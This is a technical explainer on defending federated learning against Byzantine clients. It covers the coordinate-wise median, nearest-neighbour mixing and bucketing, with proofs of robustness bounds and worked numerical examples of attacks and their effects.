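# Nearest-neighbour mixing with coordinate-wise median for aggregating client updates under Byzantine attack

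## Distributed training when some clients send arbitrary updates

Federated learning lets many devices or organisations train one machine-learning model without pooling their data. Each participant, called a client, keeps its data and sends a central server only an update, which is a proposed change to the model. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) introduced the approach for phones, whose photos and typed text are private and often bulky. The approach is vulnerable because the server cannot inspect the data behind an update. A Byzantine client is one that may send the server any vector, whether because of a software bug, poisoned data or malice. The name comes from an allegory about generals besieging a city, some of whom are traitors.

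In one defence, the server replaces each update with the average of the updates closest to it, then takes the median of these averages in each coordinate and updates the model with the result. *Fixing by Mixing* (Allouah, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) introduced the averaging step as nearest-neighbour mixing (NNM). *Private Aggregation for Byzantine-Resilient Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2025) builds a privacy scheme around NNM, and *Accelerating Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning with Compressed Communication* (2026) applies it before rules such as the coordinate-wise median.

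### One round, and how one client can ruin it

A model is a list of d numbers, its parameters, written θ. The loss measures how badly the model does on some data, and the gradient of the loss is a vector with one entry per parameter, which points in the direction where the loss rises fastest. A basic training round has four steps:

1. The server sends the current model θₜ to every client.
2. Client i computes the gradient gᵢ of the loss on its own data and sends it back.
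3. The server turns the n vectors into a single vector R with an aggregation rule.
4. The server steps against R, setting θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − γR, where γ is a small positive number, the learning rate.

Ordinary training uses the plain average in step 3. This is the right choice when the clients are honest, because the average of the gradients is the gradient of the average loss.

Suppose three clients train a model with two parameters. The two honest clients send (1, 4) and (3, 2), whose average is (2, 3). The third client wants the server's average to be (−2, −3), which would push the model uphill on the honest clients' loss. It multiplies this target by three, subtracts the two honest updates, and sends (−10, −15). The server then averages the three updates and gets (−2, −3). The third client can produce any other average the same way.

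Weighting the clients differently does not help. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved that a single Byzantine client can dictate the output of any weighted sum with fixed non-zero weights. Giving that client a weight of zero would solve the problem, but the server would have to know which client it is. The attacker must know the other updates to set the output exactly, but it can wreck the training without them by sending an enormous update.

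Blanchard and colleagues showed that an obvious repair, picking the received vector with the smallest sum of squared distances to all the others, tolerates one Byzantine client but not two. Suppose three honest clients send 1, 2 and 3. One attacker sends 1000 as a decoy, and its accomplice sends 251.5, the average of the other four numbers. The average of a set of numbers minimises the sum of squared distances to them, so the server picks 251.5. The threat model therefore has to include collusion.

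### What the attackers may do

The usual assumptions are deliberately pessimistic:

- Up to f of the n clients are Byzantine. The server does not know which ones, and the set stays the same throughout training.
- The Byzantine clients know the server's aggregation rule and every honest update before they choose their own vectors, and they coordinate.
- The server itself is honest. It has no clean data of its own, and so no trustworthy gradient to compare the others with.
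- The server works with an assumed number of Byzantine clients, f̂. The basic guarantees take f̂ to equal f.

Few real attackers would see every honest update in time to use it, but assuming that they do gives a guarantee that also covers all weaker attackers. Assuming that the set of attackers is fixed, however, limits what the guarantee covers. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020) showed in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* that if different clients may turn Byzantine in each round, no algorithm is guaranteed to converge to the optimum.

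All of this also requires f to be below n/2. Suppose four clients send 0, 0, 100 and 100, and two of them are Byzantine. The right answer is 0 if the first two are honest and 100 if the last two are. The server receives the same four numbers in both cases and has to give the same answer, so it is wrong by at least 50 in one of them. Replacing 100 with a million raises that minimum error to 500,000. Liu, Gupta and Vaidya (2021), in *Approximate Byzantine Fault-Tolerance in Distributed Optimization*, proved more generally that no deterministic algorithm can guarantee any finite error once f reaches n/2.

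### The honest mean and the spread around it

The server tries to estimate the honest mean, which is the average of the updates from the n − f honest clients. It cannot aim for an average over all n clients because nobody knows what a Byzantine client would have sent had it followed the protocol.

If most clients were honest and all honest clients sent the same vector, the server could take the vector that more than half of the clients had sent. The problem is difficult only because honest clients disagree with each other. Some of that disagreement is permanent, because their data differ. McMahan and colleagues treat this difference in data as a defining property of federated learning, because the data on a phone reflect one person's use of it and do not represent the population.

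Such differences between honest clients' data, and so between their gradients, are called heterogeneity. The standard way to quantify it is a bound G² on the mean squared distance of the honest gradients from their mean ḡ:

(1/(n − f)) · Σ ‖gᵢ − ḡ‖² ≤ G²

The sum runs over the honest clients, the gᵢ are gradients on their full local datasets, and the inequality must hold at every model θ. In the three-client example, each honest gradient lies at squared distance 2 from the honest mean (2, 3), so G² would have to be at least 2.

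A small example shows why such a bound is necessary even when most clients are honest. Five clients, two of them Byzantine, send 0, 0, 0, x and x. The honest updates could be the three zeros, with mean 0, or one zero and both x's, with mean 2x/3. In the second case the mean squared distance from the honest mean is 2x²/9, so the bound allows x to be as large as 3G/√2, which puts the two possible means √2·G apart. Any answer the server gives is then off by at least G/√2 in one of the two cases. A better aggregation rule cannot remove this error, and without a bound on G it can be arbitrarily large.

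The G² bound is a convenient but strong assumption. In *Robust Distributed Learning*, Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023) pointed out that it fails even for least-squares regression, one of the simplest learning tasks. In their counterexample, the model is a single number θ and two honest clients hold one data point each. One client's gradient is θ and the other's is always 0, so their mean squared distance from the average gradient is θ²/4, which exceeds any fixed G² once θ is large enough. They also found that where the bound holds, G² may be so large in practice that the resulting guarantee is too weak to be useful.

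An alternative assumption lets the spread of the honest clients' gradients grow with the size of their average ḡ, up to G² + B²‖ḡ‖². This covers many more problems but lowers the breakdown point, the fraction of Byzantine clients at which no bound on the error remains, from 1/2 to 1/(2 + B²), which is 1/3 when B = 1.

### Why rare data looks like an attack

A phone keyboard model might be trained on a thousand clients, one of whom writes in Welsh. That client's gradient is large in the entries that govern Welsh words, where nearly everyone else's is close to zero. An attacker who wanted the keyboard to suggest a planted phrase might send a similar gradient. The server receives two vectors far from the rest and cannot tell from them which one comes from real text. If it discards both, the model never learns Welsh, but if it keeps both, the attacker's update also changes the model.

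The coordinate-wise median lowers accuracy even when no client is attacking. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, trained a handwritten-digit classifier on 20 honest clients, with some digits much rarer than others. When the clients' data differed, plain averaging reached 98.75% accuracy and the median reached 80.36%. When all clients drew from the same distribution, the median reached 97.72%. The drop corresponds to learning only the two or three most common digits.

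Byzantine clients can also be mistaken for honest ones. In the same paper, Karimireddy and colleagues describe the mimic attack, in which the Byzantine clients all copy the update of one honest client. Every vector the server receives is then one that an honest client computed, so filtering out implausible vectors does not help.

### Noise and client momentum

Honest updates also differ temporarily because clients normally estimate the gradient from a small random batch of examples in each round, as computing it on a whole dataset is slow. Attackers can hide in the resulting noise by pushing slightly in a constant direction, which looks unremarkable in any one round but adds up over hundreds. In *Learning from History*, Karimireddy and colleagues proved that any method that ignores who sent what in earlier rounds, as the coordinate-wise median does on its own, is left with an error that more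 training does not remove.

Their remedy is client momentum. Instead of its latest gradient, each client sends a running average of its own gradients:

mₜ = β·mₜ₋₁ + (1 − β)·gₜ

The average starts at zero, and β lies between 0 and 1. With β = 0.9, a common setting, it covers roughly the last ten gradients. If the noise is independent from round to round and the model moves slowly, averaging reduces the noise variance by a factor of (1 + β)/(1 − β), here 19. It does not shrink a constant malicious push, which therefore stands out more against the noise. *Dynamic Byzantine-Robust Learning* (2024) calls this the leading approach in the field, and the main experiments in *Fixing by Mixing* also use it.

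Momentum does not reduce heterogeneity, though. The Welsh speaker's gradient points in an unusual direction in every round, so its running average does too. Larger batches fail for the same reason. Mixing is meant to address this heterogeneity.

### One gradient or many local steps

So far each client has sent a single gradient, or an average of such gradients. McMahan and colleagues call the single-gradient scheme FedSGD (federated stochastic gradient descent). They mainly proposed FedAvg (federated averaging), in which a client takes several gradient steps on its own copy of the model before sending back the result. A phone with 600 examples that goes through them five times in batches of ten takes 300 steps per round. They wanted to reduce communication because phones compute quickly but upload slowly, and FedAvg needed 10 to 100 times fewer rounds than FedSGD.

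In the original FedAvg, the client returns its whole new model. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (Allouah, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2024) analyses a Byzantine-robust version in which the client returns the difference between its new model and the one it received. That difference already points in a descent direction, so the server adds the aggregate instead of subtracting it as it would with a gradient. The aggregation rule works the same way whether the n vectors are gradients, momentum vectors or model differences, so "update" here means any of them.

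Most theoretical guarantees assume that each round, clients take one local step and the server hears from all of them. With more local steps, honest clients drift further apart, each towards the optimum for its own data. Allouah and colleagues found that carefully chosen step sizes can limit this drift, and that the error due to Byzantine clients may even fall as local steps increase, because each update averages out more noise. Contacting only a random sample of clients is riskier, since if the samples are small, one will eventually contain a Byzantine majority.

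### Making heterogeneity to order

Standard image datasets are not divided among clients, so researchers testing a defence have to create the differences between clients themselves. They usually use the Dirichlet distribution, a probability distribution over lists of proportions. Hsu, Qi and Brown (2019), in *Measuring the Effects of Non-Identical Data Distribution for Federated Visual Classification*, used it to draw a separate mix of classes for each client, then assigned images to match. The parameter α controls how far the mixes differ: every client's mix approaches that of the whole dataset as α grows, and each client ends up with a single class as α approaches zero.

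Skewed data across clients can severely harm training even without an attacker. Hsu and colleagues split CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, among 100 honest clients. FedAvg's accuracy fell to 30.1% in the most skewed settings, compared with 86.0% for the same kind of model trained on the pooled data.

Values of α are not always comparable between papers. *Fixing by Mixing* calls α = 0.1 extreme, 1 moderate and 10 low heterogeneity, while *Rethinking LoRA for Data Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2026) calls 0.5 severe. Hsu and colleagues also divide α among the classes, whereas *Rethinking LoRA* gives each class the full α, so with ten equally common classes, α = 1 in the first convention is as skewed as α = 0.1 in the second. α alone does not determine G², which also depends on the model and the stage of training. The split varies only how common each class is, so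 two clients with the same mix of digits but very different handwriting would count as identical.

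## What the coordinate-wise median bounds, and what it misses

To compute the coordinate-wise median, the server sorts the n client values for each parameter separately and keeps the middle one, or the midpoint of the two middle ones if n is even. The server does not need an estimate of how many clients are Byzantine.

In the earlier example with three clients, the honest ones sent (1, 4) and (3, 2) and the attacker sent (−10, −15). The sorted first entries are −10, 1 and 3, and the sorted second entries are −15, 2 and 4, so the coordinate-wise median is (1, 2). No client sent that vector, since its first entry comes from one honest client and its second from the other.

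The result also differs from the honest mean, (2, 3), but whatever the attacker sends, the first entry of the median stays between 1 and 3 and the second between 2 and 4. As long as fewer than half of the clients are Byzantine, every entry of the median lies between the smallest and largest honest values for that entry. A single client can no longer dictate the output, as it can with averaging. But the honest values may be far apart, so this bound does not guarantee that the output is close to their mean.

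### The original guarantee, for identically distributed data

Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, were the first to work out how accurate a model trained with the coordinate-wise median would be. They assumed that every client holds N examples, all drawn independently from the same distribution, so that honest gradients differ only by the luck of the draw. For strongly convex losses (bowl-shaped ones with a single minimum), they proved that the distance between the trained model and the best possible one is at most of the order of

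(f/n)/√N + 1/√(nN) + 1/N

leaving out constants, logarithms and the dependence on the number of parameters d. The factor 1/√N is the typical random error of one client's gradient, and f/n is the attackers' share of the clients. The term 1/√(nN) is the ordinary statistical error of learning from nN examples, which would be there without any attack. With 100 clients, 10 of them Byzantine, and 10,000 examples each, both terms equal 0.001. Yin and colleagues also proved that no algorithm can avoid either of them.

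The last term, 1/N, is specific to the median. It arises because gradients can have a lopsided distribution, whose median differs from its mean. Averaging over more examples brings the distribution of each client's gradient closer to a symmetric bell curve, whose median and mean coincide, so this error falls quickly as N grows. The term no longer matters once each client has at least about as many examples as there are clients.

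This is a strong result, but besides identical distributions, the theorem requires the number of honest clients to exceed four times the number of model parameters multiplied by a logarithm. A neural network with millions of parameters will not meet that condition. Neither does Yin and colleagues' experiment, in which 40 clients trained a digit classifier with several thousand parameters. The median still worked there. When 5% of the clients trained on false labels, accuracy with plain averaging fell from 88.0% to 76.8%, while the median kept it at 87.2%.

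### A guarantee for any set of updates

In *Fixing by Mixing*, Allouah and colleagues replaced the statistical assumptions with a condition on the aggregation rule alone. A rule F is (f, κ)-robust, for f < n/2, if for any vectors x₁, …, xₙ and every subset S of n − f of them,

‖F(x₁, …, xₙ) − x̄_S‖² ≤ κ · (1/(n − f)) · Σ ‖xᵢ − x̄_S‖²

where x̄_S is the average of the vectors in S and the sum runs over S. The left side is the squared error of the rule if S is the honest group, and the right side is κ times the variance of that group. The inequality has to hold for every S because the server does not know which group is honest. One of the subsets is the right one, so the bound covers it.

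The condition involves no probabilities, so it holds whatever vectors the attackers send. It also implies that if n − f clients send the same vector, the rule must return that vector, since the variance of that group is zero.

In the three-client example, there are three possible honest pairs:

| Pair taken as honest | Mean of the pair | Squared error of the median (1, 2) | Variance of the pair | Error ÷ variance |
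|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 4) and (3, 2) | (2, 3) | 2 | 2 | 1.00 |
| (1, 4) and (−10, −15) | (−4.5, −5.5) | 86.5 | 120.5 | 0.72 |
| (3, 2) and (−10, −15) | (−3.5, −6.5) | 92.5 | 114.5 | 0.81 |

So κ = 1 is enough for these three vectors. A proof has to cover all possible vectors, and Allouah and colleagues proved that the coordinate-wise median is (f, κ)-robust with

κ = 4(1 + f/(n − 2f))²

This is about 5 when 10% of the clients are Byzantine and 36 when 40% are. It grows without limit as f approaches n/2, because no rule can bound the error there.

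### The proof when each update is one number

Suppose first that each client sends a single number. The proof uses the fact that the median m minimises the sum of the distances to all n numbers. Moving a point slightly to the right increases its distance to every number on its left and decreases its distance to every number on its right by the same amount, so the sum is lowest when equally many numbers lie on each side.

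The geometric median is the point with the smallest sum of distances to the inputs. It is the same as the coordinate-wise median in one dimension, but the two are different rules in higher dimensions. Allouah and colleagues prove the bound for the geometric median by adapting an argument from Karimireddy and colleagues, so the bound also holds for the one-dimensional median.

Let S be any group of n − f of the numbers and μ its mean.

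1. For each xᵢ in S, the triangle inequality gives |m − xᵢ| ≥ |m − μ| − |xᵢ − μ|.
2. For each of the f numbers outside S, it gives |m − xᵢ| ≥ |xᵢ − μ| − |m − μ|.
3. Adding up all n inequalities shows that the sum of distances from m is at least (n − 2f)·|m − μ|, plus the distances from μ to the numbers outside S, minus the distances from μ to the numbers in S.
4. Since m minimises the sum of distances, that sum is at most the sum of the distances from μ to all n numbers. The distances from μ to the numbers outside S now appear on both sides and cancel, which leaves (n − 2f)·|m − μ| ≤ 2·Σ |xᵢ − μ|, with the sum running over S only.
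5. The square of a sum of n − f numbers is at most n − f times the sum of their squares. Squaring both sides therefore gives (m − μ)² ≤ 4·((n − f)/(n − 2f))² · (1/(n − f))·Σ (xᵢ − μ)².

Since (n − f)/(n − 2f) equals 1 + f/(n − 2f), this is the claimed bound. The median is robust because of the cancellation in step 4. If an attacker's number lies a million away from μ, it adds a million to both sides and cancels.

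### From one number to d

With d parameters there are d separate medians, each with its own error, and one might expect the errors to pile up. They do, but the variance piles up at the same rate. The squared distance between two vectors is the sum of the squared differences between their entries. Applying the one-dimensional bound to every entry k, with the same group S each time, gives

‖F − x̄_S‖² = Σₖ (Fₖ − x̄_S,ₖ)² ≤ Σₖ κ · (variance of S in entry k) = κ · (variance of S)

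The same κ therefore works in any number of dimensions. This step uses no property specific to the median, so it applies to every rule that aggregates each coordinate separately.

Earlier analyses did not show this. In *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums*, Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022) bounded the median's error by the largest distance between any two honest updates, multiplied by n/(2(n − f)) and by the smaller of √d and 2√(n − f). For 1,000 clients, 100 of them Byzantine, and a large model, the multiplier is about 33. Allouah and colleagues' result implies a multiplier of √2·(1 + f/(n − 2f)) for the same distance, which is about 1.6. The older bound is looser because its proof takes the largest honest gap in each coordinate separately, although each gap may come from a different pair of clients.

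Karimireddy and colleagues also obtained a factor of d in their bound for the median after bucketing, which first averages randomly chosen groups of updates. They suspected that the factor came from using Euclidean distance, but the argument above uses Euclidean distance throughout and has no such factor.

Squaring is not essential either. *Byzantine-Robust Optimization under $(L_0, L_1)$-Smoothness* (Bolatov, Horváth et al., 2026) uses a version of the definition that compares the unsquared error with the average distance from the honest mean, and its coefficient for the median includes a factor of √d. This factor is avoidable because Step 4 holds in every entry, and applying the triangle inequality to the resulting vectors gives a coefficient of 2(1 + f/(n − 2f)) for any d.

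Although κ does not depend on the dimension d, the bound on the squared error can still grow with d, because the variance on the right-hand side adds up all d entries. If honest updates vary by about 1 in every entry, their variance is about d. Statisticians often use a stricter measure, the largest variance in any single direction. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022) puts the median's worst-case error by that measure at √d times the best achievable. Spectral methods, which search for directions with suspicious spread, can do better, but Karimireddy and colleagues considered those proposed for heterogeneous clients infeasible for large models, since their running time grows at least as fast as d².

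### One attacker among seventeen

The more serious weakness appears with a single parameter. Suppose 17 clients train a model and one is Byzantine. Eight honest clients send −1, the other eight send +1, and the attacker sends +1. The honest mean is 0 and the honest variance is 1. Nine of the 17 values are +1, so the median is 1. Its squared error equals the honest variance, so κ cannot be below 1.

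Had the attacker sent −1, the median would have been −1, so one client in 17 chooses the direction of the step. It does so with a value that eight honest clients also sent. Plain averaging, which the median is supposed to improve on, would have returned 1/17. (Mixing the updates first brings the median down to 1/8.)

Adding honest clients does not shrink the gap between the median and the honest mean. With 850 clients on each side and one attacker, the attacker is less than 0.06% of the clients, but the median is still 1 and the honest mean is still 0. Allouah and colleagues used this construction to prove that κ is at least 1/3 for the coordinate-wise median whenever there is an attacker, however small f/n is. The same holds for the geometric median and for Krum, a rule that returns the update closest to its n − f nearest neighbours.

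Any number larger than a valid κ is also valid, so the formula 4(1 + f/(n − 2f))² may overstate the median's worst-case error. Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, proposed using the smallest valid value, which they call κ*. They showed that some bounds researchers had considered tight are loose, and they listed κ* for the coordinate-wise median as an open problem.

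For an odd number of clients, counting is enough to find it. Write n = 2k + 1 and suppose that the median lies a distance t above the mean of S. (If it lies below, the argument is the mirror image.) At least k + 1 of the n values are at or above the median, and at most f of those are outside S. So at least q = k + 1 − f members of S lie t or more above their own mean. The other k members must make up for this by lying a total of at least qt below it. The squared deviations are smallest if those k members share the shortfall equally, and they then add up to at least qt² + (qt)²/k. Dividing by n − f, which equals q + k, shows that the variance is at least qt²/k. The squared error t² is therefore at most k/q times the variance, and so

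κ* = k/(k + 1 − f) = (n − 1)/(n + 1 − 2f)

The bound is exact, because two clusters of values, with the attackers joining the upper one, reach it. The step from one number to d extends it to vectors. For 17 clients:

| Byzantine clients f | Allouah and colleagues' κ | Exact κ* |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0 | 0.89 |
| 1 | 4.6 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 5.3 | 1.14 |
| 4 | 8.3 | 1.60 |
| 6 | 19.4 | 2.67 |
| 8 | 324 | 8.00 |

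The published constant is thus quite loose, and becomes looser as f approaches half of the clients. The −1/+1 example is the worst case for one attacker among 17. The exact value still confirms the weakness, because with few attackers κ* settles near 1 instead of falling towards zero. With one attacker among 17, the lowest value any rule could reach is 1/15.

### Why fewer attackers do not mean a smaller error

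Because the median depends on ranks, a few attackers can move it only a few places along the sorted list of honest values. The resulting error depends on how far apart those values are. If many honest clients follow a bell curve, the values near the middle are close together, and 1% of the clients attacking from above move the median by only about 0.013 standard deviations. This is why the attackers' share f/n appears as a factor in Yin and colleagues' bound. In the −1/+1 example, no honest values lie between the two extremes, so moving one place along the list can shift the median all the way from one to the other.

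The definition of (f, κ)-robustness covers every possible set of updates, so κ has to allow for such gaps. It is a worst-case figure, and the median will do much better than that when honest values are close together.

The coordinate-wise trimmed mean, another simple rule, avoids the problem. It discards the f largest and f smallest values in each entry and averages the rest. In the example, this leaves seven values of −1 and eight of +1, whose average is 1/15. Allouah and colleagues proved that its κ is at most (6f/(n − 2f))·(1 + f/(n − 2f)), which shrinks with f/n. However, the server must choose how many values to discard, and Yin and colleagues' theorem for the trimmed mean needs stronger assumptions about extreme gradients than their theorem for the median. The median doesn't require a guess at f, but this advantage is smaller when it is combined with mixing, which needs an estimate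 of f anyway.

### The cost when client data differ

Two clusters with a gap between them are a natural result of heterogeneity. Suppose the model is a single number θ. Eight honest clients have the loss (θ − 1)²/2, so θ = 1 fits their data best. The other eight have the loss (θ + 1)²/2, so θ = −1 fits theirs best. The gradients are θ − 1 and θ + 1. The average honest loss is lowest at θ = 0, where it equals 0.5.

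The attacker now copies a client from the second group in every round, as in the mimic attack. The median is always θ + 1, so training ends at θ = −1. The model fits half of the honest clients perfectly, but the average honest loss is 1, twice the minimum. With plain averaging, the same attack would have moved the model only to θ = −1/17. Neither longer training nor client momentum corrects the error.

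The median can be far from the mean even without an attacker. Karimireddy and colleagues point out that if an odd number of honest clients hold values of −1 and +1 in nearly equal numbers, the true mean is close to 0 but the median is −1 or +1. The row for f = 0 in the table above describes this case. With 17 honest clients, the squared error can reach 89% of the variance, while plain averaging would have no error.

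The median can similarly discard gradients from rare data. If fewer than half of the clients have a non-zero gradient in some entry, the median of that entry is zero, however large those gradients are. In the phone keyboard example, this blocks the attacker's planted phrase but also removes the Welsh speaker's gradient for Welsh words. Karimireddy and colleagues give a similar explanation for the loss of accuracy in their digit experiment.

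In an extreme case, the coordinate-wise median discards every client's contribution. Three honest clients, each with examples of a different class, might send the gradients (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Their mean is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), and a small step against it would lower the average loss. But their median is (0, 0, 0), so the model doesn't change.

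## How nearest-neighbour mixing changes the updates

If the three gradients in the last example were averaged before taking the median, every client's gradient would become (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), and the median would equal the honest mean. Nearest-neighbour mixing does this when the server assumes there are no attackers. When the server assumes f attackers, mixing replaces each update with the average of all updates except the f farthest from it.

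### The procedure

The server has received the updates x₁, …, xₙ and knows f.

1. It computes the distance ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖ between every pair of updates. With 17 clients, there are 136 pairs.
2. For each update xᵢ, it sorts all the updates by their distance from xᵢ and keeps the n − f nearest. These include xᵢ itself, at distance zero.
3. It replaces xᵢ with the average of those neighbours, yᵢ = (1/(n − f)) · Σ xⱼ.
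4. It takes the median of the mixed updates y₁, …, yₙ in every coordinate.

Steps 1 to 3 are NNM as Allouah and colleagues defined it, with ties broken arbitrarily. Any robust aggregation rule can follow in step 4. Mixing takes more computation than the median because it compares every pair of updates.

The server removes no clients and never decides which are Byzantine. An update that is missing from one average may appear in another. An attacker's update can be among an honest client's neighbours, and the attacker's own neighbour average enters the median with the same weight as the others. But each set of n − f neighbours contains at least n − 2f honest updates. With four attackers among 17 clients, at least nine of the 13 neighbours are honest.

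### Five clients, one attacker

Suppose four honest clients send 0, 1, 4 and 7, whose mean is 3, and a fifth, Byzantine client sends b. Since n = 5 and f = 1, each update's neighbour set contains four of the five values and leaves out the one farthest from that update. The table lists every neighbour set and its average for four choices of b.

| Update | b = 5 | b = 7.9 | b = 8.1 | b = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
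| 0 | 0, 1, 4, 5 → 2.5 | 0, 1, 4, 7 → 3 | 0, 1, 4, 7 → 3 | 0, 1, 4, 7 → 3 |
| 1 | 0, 1, 4, 5 → 2.5 | 0, 1, 4, 7 → 3 | 0, 1, 4, 7 → 3 | 0, 1, 4, 7 → 3 |
| 4 | 1, 4, 5, 7 → 4.25 | 1, 4, 7, 7.9 → 4.975 | 0, 1, 4, 7 → 3 | 0, 1, 4, 7 → 3 |
| 7 | 1, 4, 5, 7 → 4.25 | 1, 4, 7, 7.9 → 4.975 | 1, 4, 7, 8.1 → 5.025 | 0, 1, 4, 7 → 3 |
| b | 1, 4, 5, 7 → 4.25 | 1, 4, 7, 7.9 → 4.975 | 1, 4, 7, 8.1 → 5.025 | 1, 4, 7, 100 → 28 |
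| **Mixing, then median** | **4.25** | **4.975** | **3** | **3** |
| **Median alone** | **4** | **4** | **4** | **4** |

At b = 100, the neighbour set of every honest client contains the same four honest values and excludes the attacker's, so each set averages to the honest mean of 3. The values after mixing are 3, 3, 3, 3 and 28, and their median is 3, with zero error. Without mixing, the median is 4, and so is the trimmed mean, which discards 0 and 100 and averages the rest.

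In any number of dimensions, if every attacker's vector is farther from each honest update than any other honest update is, mixing replaces all n − f honest updates with the honest mean. Because honest clients are a majority, the median in every coordinate is then the honest mean, so such exaggerated attacks have no effect.

The median is still needed because the attacker can give its own mixed update any value. That update is 28 here, and would be 250,003 if the attacker sent a million. Averaging the mixed updates instead would let that value distort the result.

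At b = 5 the attacker does better. Its value is now in all five neighbour sets, and the output rises to 4.25. At b = 7.9 only three of the sets contain it, but that is enough to determine the median. The output is then 4.975, and the error is almost twice that of the median alone. Part of this error arises because the clients holding 4 and 7 drop the honest value 0 to make room for the attacker's.

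The attack weakens abruptly once b exceeds 8. The client holding 4 is at distance 4 from the honest value 0, so it then drops b, which is farther away, instead of 0. Only two mixed updates still include the attacker's value, and the output falls from almost 5 to exactly 3. At b = 8, the two values are equally far from 4, and the tie-break determines which one the client drops.

### How far a hidden attacker can move the result

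The same comparison of distances limits the damage. Bolatov and colleagues note in their proof that every vector in a neighbour set is at least as close to the centre as every vector outside it, so an attacker's vector that replaces an honest one is no farther from the centre than the one it replaced. If the honest vector was at distance r, the swap moves the average by at most 2r/(n − f). For the client holding 4, r and n − f are both 4, so the limit is 2. The attack at b = 7.9 moves this client's average by 1.975.

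This limit depends on how far apart the honest clients are. An attacker gains more on the emptier side of the data, which is below zero in this example. The table gives the output for every possible b.

| Attacker sends b | Median alone | Mixing, then median |
|---|---|---|
| below −5 | 1 | 3 |
| −5 to 1 | 1 | (b + 5)/4, rising from 0 to 1.5 |
| 1 to 3.5 | b | (b + 5)/4, rising from 1.5 to 2.125 |
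| 3.5 to 4 | b | (b + 12)/4, rising from 3.875 to 4 |
| 4 to 8 | 4 | (b + 12)/4, rising from 4 to 5 |
| above 8 | 4 | 3 |

The attacker does the most damage by sending a value just above −5. At b = −4.9, the clients holding 0 and 1 both drop the honest value 7 and keep the attacker's, and the output is 0.025, whereas the median alone would return 1. The squared error after mixing is 8.85, which is 1.18 times the honest variance of 7.5. The exact κ* of the median alone is 1 for one attacker among five clients, so the worst case is worse with mixing.

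Mixing is more useful when attackers are a small share of the clients. In the earlier example with 17 clients at −1 or +1, it lowered the median from 1 to 1/8, while the honest mean is 0. Each client averages 16 values. A client at −1 keeps eight values of each kind and gets 0, while a client at +1 keeps nine values of +1 and seven of −1 and gets 1/8. The attacker still decides which group has the majority, but the groups are now only 1/8 apart. With 850 honest clients on each side, they are 1/850 apart.

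Large gaps between honest values make the median fragile. Mixing narrows these gaps, but it also lets some Byzantine updates into the averages. Which effect is larger depends on n, f and the attack.

The jumps are a separate weakness, because a tiny change in one update can change a neighbour set and move the output abruptly, while the median alone changes gradually. The jumps also make the most damaging attack sensitive to small errors, since an attacker who aims for 7.9 and overshoots by 0.2 achieves nothing. But attackers who see every honest update first can stop just short of the threshold.

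### Neighbours in all dimensions at once

When the model has more than one parameter, mixing chooses neighbours by the distance between whole update vectors and uses the same neighbours for every entry. The median is then computed separately for each entry. An attacker can exploit this difference by sending an update that is close to the honest ones in most entries and far from them in a few.

The example can be extended with a second parameter on which all the honest clients agree. They then send (0, 0), (1, 0), (4, 0) and (7, 0), so the honest mean is (3, 0). The attacker sends (3, 5).

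| Update | Farthest update, which it drops | Mixed update |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (7, 0), at distance 7 | (2, 1.25) |
| (1, 0) | (7, 0), at distance 6 | (2, 1.25) |
| (4, 0) | (3, 5), at distance 5.1 | (3, 0) |
| (7, 0) | (0, 0), at distance 7 | (3.75, 1.25) |
| (3, 5) | (7, 0), at distance 6.4 | (2, 1.25) |

The median of the mixed updates is (2, 1.25). Without mixing, the median would have been (3, 0), which equals the honest mean. Differences between the honest updates in the first parameter let the attacker change the second, where the honest values are all 0. With mixing, an entry of the output can therefore fall outside the range of the honest values.

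A large model leaves considerable room for this. Suppose 16 honest clients and one attacker train a model with a million parameters, and honest values vary independently with a standard deviation of 1 in each entry. Two honest updates are then about 1,414 apart. The attacker sends the honest mean with 900 added to one entry. Its vector is about 1,345 from every honest update, which is less than the distance between honest updates, so all of them include it among their 16 neighbours. Each mixed update is off by about 900/16, or 56 standard deviations, in that entry, and so is the median.

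This does not contradict (f, κ)-robustness, which limits only the total squared error over all entries. Here that total is about 3,200, which is small compared with the variance of about a million but can still mean a very large error in one parameter.

The shared neighbours help in the opposite case. If the attacker had sent (3, 100) in the five-client example, every honest client would have dropped the whole vector, including the plausible 3, and the result would have been exactly (3, 0).

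Nearest-neighbour mixing gives no special protection to rare but honest data. The Welsh speaker's update from the keyboard example may be the farthest from everyone else's. If f = 1 and the attacker sends a more extreme update, the other clients' averages leave out the attacker's update and include the Welsh speaker's. If the attacker sends an update closer to the rest, those averages leave out the Welsh speaker's instead.

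### Random groups instead of neighbours

Before NNM, Karimireddy and colleagues proposed bucketing, a simpler way to make updates more alike. The server shuffles the updates, divides them into groups of s, and averages each group, without computing distances between updates. It then applies a robust rule such as the median to the ⌈n/s⌉ averages.

Replacing honest updates with averages of s randomly chosen ones divides the expected squared distance between them by s. In experiments, groups of two were enough to improve the accuracy of the coordinate-wise median considerably. On the unevenly distributed digits from the first section, accuracy rose from 80.36% to 95.59% with no attack, and from 64.27% to 78.60% when 5 of 25 clients carried out the mimic attack. Plain averaging still did better in both tests, with 98.74% and 92.67%.

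Because the groups are random, one attacker can spoil all the honest updates in its group. Karimireddy and colleagues acknowledged this trade-off, and Allouah and colleagues based two counterexamples on it.

Allouah and colleagues' first counterexample has no attackers. For any shuffle the server draws, some sets of updates would put identical vectors in every group, so averaging would not reduce the variance. Suppose four honest clients send 0, 0, 6 and 6, and the group size s is 2. In one draw out of three, the server pairs the zeros together and the sixes together, so the group averages are 0 and 6 and the variance is still 9. In the other two, both averages are 3. Bucketing therefore reduces the variance on average over many draws, but not necessarily in any particular round. Allouah and colleagues argue that the rounds without a reduction give attackers their best opportunities.

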